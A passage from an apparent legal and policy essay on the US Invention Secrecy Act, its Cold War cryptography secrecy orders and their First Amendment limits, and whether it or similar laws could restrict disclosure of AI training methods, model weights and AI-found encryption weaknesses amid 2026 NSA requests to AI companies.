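The government's best reply is that the inventor chose to apply for a patent. Inman said Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in an academic journal. In his view, a patent applicant intends to share the invention only for profit and so has a weak claim to academic freedom.

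That argument could justify withholding the patent, but a secrecy order also forbids papers and talks about the invention. The Patent Office told Congress in 1980 that an order remains in force even if the applicant abandons the application. Inman's view of patents is also too narrow, because a patent publishes the invention, and Davida said most of any profit would have gone to his university.

Compensation answers the objection that the government is taking property, but it does not restore the inventor's freedom to speak or give the public the missing information. Few inventors had sought compensation. The House Committee on Government Operations learned that the Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and had denied ten of them.

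The right of appeal also offers less protection than it seems to. In 1980 the Patent Office had records of three appeals to the Secretary of Commerce since 1958, and in each case the office rescinded the order before the Secretary ruled. This suggests that an appeal can prompt an agency to reconsider, but the Secretary had not decided any of them. The inventor also has to begin the process, whereas in the Pentagon Papers case the government had to go to court and prove its claim.

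The government has a stronger argument when the danger is extreme. A Justice Department witness told the subcommittee that the government could forbid private disclosures under "a properly drafted criminal statute" if the danger was great enough. A court might therefore uphold an order on the design of a devastating weapon even if it would strike down an order on a $100 voice scrambler. The court would still have to decide whether the Act's broad wording was acceptable.

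By 1980 no court had ruled on whether the Act violated the First Amendment, and the government had never prosecuted anyone under the Act's criminal section. Aftergood wrote in 2007 that nobody had successfully challenged the constitutionality of John Doe orders in court. The rulings on the Act described earlier, such as *Hornback*, concern compensation.

The closest decisions on speech involve laws other than the Invention Secrecy Act. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court accepted export controls on technical data about rockets and missiles, but read them narrowly to cover only data significantly related to specific items on the government's munitions list. The Justice Department advised that the ruling did not settle whether the government could restrict cryptographic ideas. In 1979, in a case under the Atomic Energy Act, a federal judge temporarily barred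 the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

### How much two reversals prove

The 1978 orders were badly suited to a field in which many people outside government were already publishing. The NSA could not recall Davida's technical report or remove spread-spectrum methods from the public domain. Both inventors also had allies who could attract attention, and the orders made their devices better known.

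But these cases became famous because the inventors protested and won, so they are not a representative sample. An inventor who obeys a secrecy order may leave almost no public record. In fiscal 1979 alone, the Patent Office issued 43 secrecy orders on applications that had arrived without classification markings.

David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, received a secrecy order in 1956 on an explosive that used rubber as a binder. He told the subcommittee that it ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production. The order lasted just over a year, and he never learned which agency had requested it.

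Orders can also last for decades when the government controls most of the expertise. In 1980 the NSA still had orders on six cipher inventions from the 1930s, four of them by its former cryptologist William Friedman. Inman said the work still deserved protection.

The two reversals are therefore good evidence that a secrecy order works poorly once similar research is circulating and the inventor is willing to fight. They are much weaker evidence about an invention that only one company understands and does not want to publish. They also provide little evidence of how well an order would work on a well-chosen target, since NSA reviewers found Davida's order unwarranted and two of the agency's directorates had opposed Nicolai's.

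## Whether the Act could stop the disclosure of AI capabilities

Some writers on AI have asked whether the government could use the Invention Secrecy Act to keep dangerous AI methods secret. Others propose new rules for AI and cite the Act to show that the United States has long restricted private research. The Act could be a useful precedent for such rules even if it is poorly suited to controlling AI.

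### Who cites the Act, and for what

In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) ranked ten existing policy tools by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security, and placed secrecy orders sixth. They thought agencies were probably already monitoring AI patent applications and might have obtained a few orders, though outsiders would have no way of knowing. But they expected the Act's role to be "quite limited," because orders apply only to patent applications and AI researchers were publishing new work online almost immediately.

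The point about open publication is weaker now that leading companies withhold some of their most capable models. But that doesn't make the Act more useful, because a company that chooses not to publish can also choose not to apply for a patent.

The argument from precedent comes mainly from people who want to slow or stop AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Better algorithms could still make AI more capable within those limits, so the treaty would also restrict some research, and the paper cites the Act as a precedent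 for doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, lists the Act as a precedent to study, and a post on the forum LessWrong that reviews past research restrictions also discusses it.

The draft treaty refers to hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography. Public records can't confirm or rule out that number because the USPTO's published counts don't sort orders by technology. Inman's testimony to Congress implies that the NSA had about 70 orders before it rescinded most of them around 1980. The agency sponsored only two orders between fiscal 2020 and 2024.

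A larger problem with the comparison is that inventors under a secrecy order can keep developing an invention they are forbidden to describe, while the draft treaty aims to stop the research itself. The Act is therefore a closer precedent for keeping AI research secret than for banning it. It would not stop a company from building a dangerous system and keeping the method secret.

### A patent application on a training method

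Suppose an AI company applies for a patent on a method that cuts the computing power needed to train a dangerous model by 90 percent. The government could certainly impose a secrecy order. The legal threshold is low. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Act's standard, "detrimental to national security," is lower than "damage to national security," the test for classifying information. The method does not have to be patentable, because the USPTO can impose the order before it finishes examining the application.

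The order would bind the company, the inventors and anyone else who knew about it. Compliance would be awkward for large AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers. A company would have to report any who had already seen the method, but it could not tell them about the order. Those researchers might still have a contractual duty of confidentiality, but they would not face the Act's criminal penalty if they did not know of the order.

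A rival or a foreign laboratory that independently found the same method could publish it. The company could also avoid the Act by keeping the method a trade secret. This is often practical for a training method, because customers see a model's answers but not how it was trained.

Fischer and colleagues expect large AI companies to challenge secrecy orders on valuable patents, which individual inventors can rarely afford to do. The compensation on record is too small to tempt these companies to settle. The inventors in *Damnjanovic*, the case about protecting aircraft from missiles, eventually received $63,000.

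### A research paper with no patent application

If the same company publishes the method in a paper and never applies for a patent, the Commissioner has no application to refer and cannot issue a secrecy order. The government can ask the company to withhold the paper, but the company can refuse. Fischer and colleagues recount that in August 1989 the computer scientist John Gilmore distributed a paper on fast, inexpensive ways to keep computer information private, despite the NSA's objections.

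The government has more control over research it pays for. NSDD-189, a Cold War presidential directive, leaves basic research largely unrestricted but requires agencies to decide, before awarding a grant or contract, whether the work should be classified. It would not cover a paper on research that a company funded itself.

If the company did apply for a patent, a secrecy order could cover the paper too, but the order would have to arrive before the authors posted the paper online.

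### A release of model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the system. A company can put weights online without a patent. A patent application would not normally contain them, since its purpose is to explain how to make and use an invention.

An order might still matter if the company had applied for a patent on the model's design, because releasing the weights could breach the order if the files revealed the secret design. The order would not bind people who had already downloaded the weights. It also would not stop the company from selling access to the model over the internet, as long as the service did not reveal the invention.

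The Act is poorly suited to stopping the disclosure of AI capabilities because Congress wrote it to suppress instructions, which an enemy would still have to follow to build the device. A model's weights are the finished product, so someone who obtains them doesn't have to build the model.

### A mathematical attack on encryption

US law does not allow patents on mathematics as such, so someone who finds a weakness in a widely used cipher has little reason to contact the USPTO. The USPTO could issue a secrecy order if the discoverer applied for a patent on a machine or process that exploited the weakness. The order would bind that applicant, but not another team that found the same weakness without knowing of the order.

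*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A secrecy order on one company's result would have left the other company free to publish, and foreign researchers could have published even if both companies had been under orders.

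### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applies whether or not anyone seeks a patent. It treats information about making nuclear weapons, and about producing special nuclear material or using it for energy, as secret from the moment someone creates it. This information is called Restricted Data, and the rule covers private research, so a physicist who worked out a nuclear bomb design at home would possess Restricted Data.

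Congress could write a similar law for AI that covered research papers, weights and mathematical attacks, but it would not bind foreign teams abroad. Fischer and colleagues ranked such a law the least likely of their ten tools. The nuclear law continued existing secrecy, because the government had funded and conducted the research inside the Manhattan Project. Private companies conduct most leading AI research, and they would lose control of work they had paid for.

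Mark and Scher (2025) are more favorable in *Governing AI R&D*, calling classification a sound policy for dangerous AI research and the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable model. They compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They acknowledge that the basic science behind the bomb was public before the war, and that building one required a huge industrial effort. This limits the comparison, because a physical barrier helped nuclear secrecy work. A country with a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, while someone with a copy of a model's weights, or a working attack on a cipher, would need far less to use it.

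Mark and Scher do cite a case in which withholding one result may have mattered a great deal. In 1940, physicists in the United States chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. But the physicists in the United States acted voluntarily, and their silence was valuable only because the Germans had made a mistake.

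The government tested its power over Restricted Data in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication that March. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article in November.

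The case shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the subject is a thermonuclear weapon, but it offers less support for restricting an ordinary paper on AI training. The injunction also failed in practice because someone else had the information and was willing to publish it, a problem that had also arisen with the cryptography orders of 1978.

### How the First Amendment would apply

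Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They write that the outcome may depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) poses such a threat. Their doubts about the legality of classification are more credible because they support it.

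They expect a licensing system for releasing AI models to do better in court, because a law can include procedures that protect developers. Congress would probably need to pass new legislation for either approach.

The law may also treat algorithms differently from weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed that he was engaged in protected speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program meant for machines. The case set no binding precedent, but Mark and Scher use it to argue that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected speech. They compare weights to object code because nobody communicates ideas by reading trillions of numbers.

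Critics could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its mechanical and expressive parts cannot be separated. No court has settled the question. If Mark and Scher are right, the Invention Secrecy Act fits both the Constitution and the technology badly, because it restricts written descriptions, which have a strong claim to constitutional protection, and usually does not cover weights, whose claim is weak.

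Export controls can also apply without a patent application. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before offering its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, and the company shut both down for everyone. It is unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

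### The NSA's requests in 2026

In private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

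VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. A Reuters story published the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says all three did. Its two anonymous sources said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October.

The same sources described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with AI companies:

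- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, what legal form they would take or which agency would enforce them. No official or lawyer appears to have publicly named the Invention Secrecy Act as a basis for the pauses or the proposed rules. The Act would not support either, because it gives agencies no power to halt research, require clearances or inspect results that nobody has tried to patent.

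The proposed first look has more in common with the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. Authors could ignore the NSA's advice under that system, but it is not clear that AI companies could do so now. The agency has an advantage it lacked then, because much of the work that worries it takes place at a few large companies with many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. It requested and obtained three pauses without any known legal order.

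An informal request also comes with fewer protections than a secrecy order. An order has a fixed term, and the invention's owner can appeal it and claim compensation. Outsiders can also count the orders. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as similar to "a secret regulatory regime," although he approves of it as proactive. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, is more critical of the administration's wider controls on AI models, calling them de facto licensing imposed in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

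### Support and objections

In a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees the results and when. He described encryption as a special case, so his remarks are not an endorsement of government control over AI research in general.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. This is a strong argument against keeping a discovery secret for decades, but a weaker one against delaying its disclosure for several months so that organizations can replace vulnerable encryption.

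Even a short delay gives competitors time to catch up. One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese developers are pursuing the same mathematics, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the American lead.

In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that the restrictions would leave people less secure because researchers have to find weaknesses before anyone can repair them. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device proposed by the Clinton administration in 1993 that would have let the government hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually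 abandoned the plan. Castro also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The government later withdrew the standard, and in his view the episode damaged confidence in the government's role in setting such standards.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations responsible for national security systems to move immediately to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found did not affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat. The NSA's warning partly answers Castro's objection, because organizations can replace old encryption without knowing the details of an attack. But the companies' reassurance makes a compulsory ban on publication harder to defend, since a court would ask whether the threat was immediate.

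Security clearances would also create a problem for foreign researchers. One of the sources told Reuters that the government could classify the work of some cryptographers from outside the United States, who could then lose access to it. AI companies would have to seek exemptions for these researchers or reserve important projects for Americans. Some of those excluded could continue the same research in another country, where neither a clearance rule nor a secrecy order would bind them.
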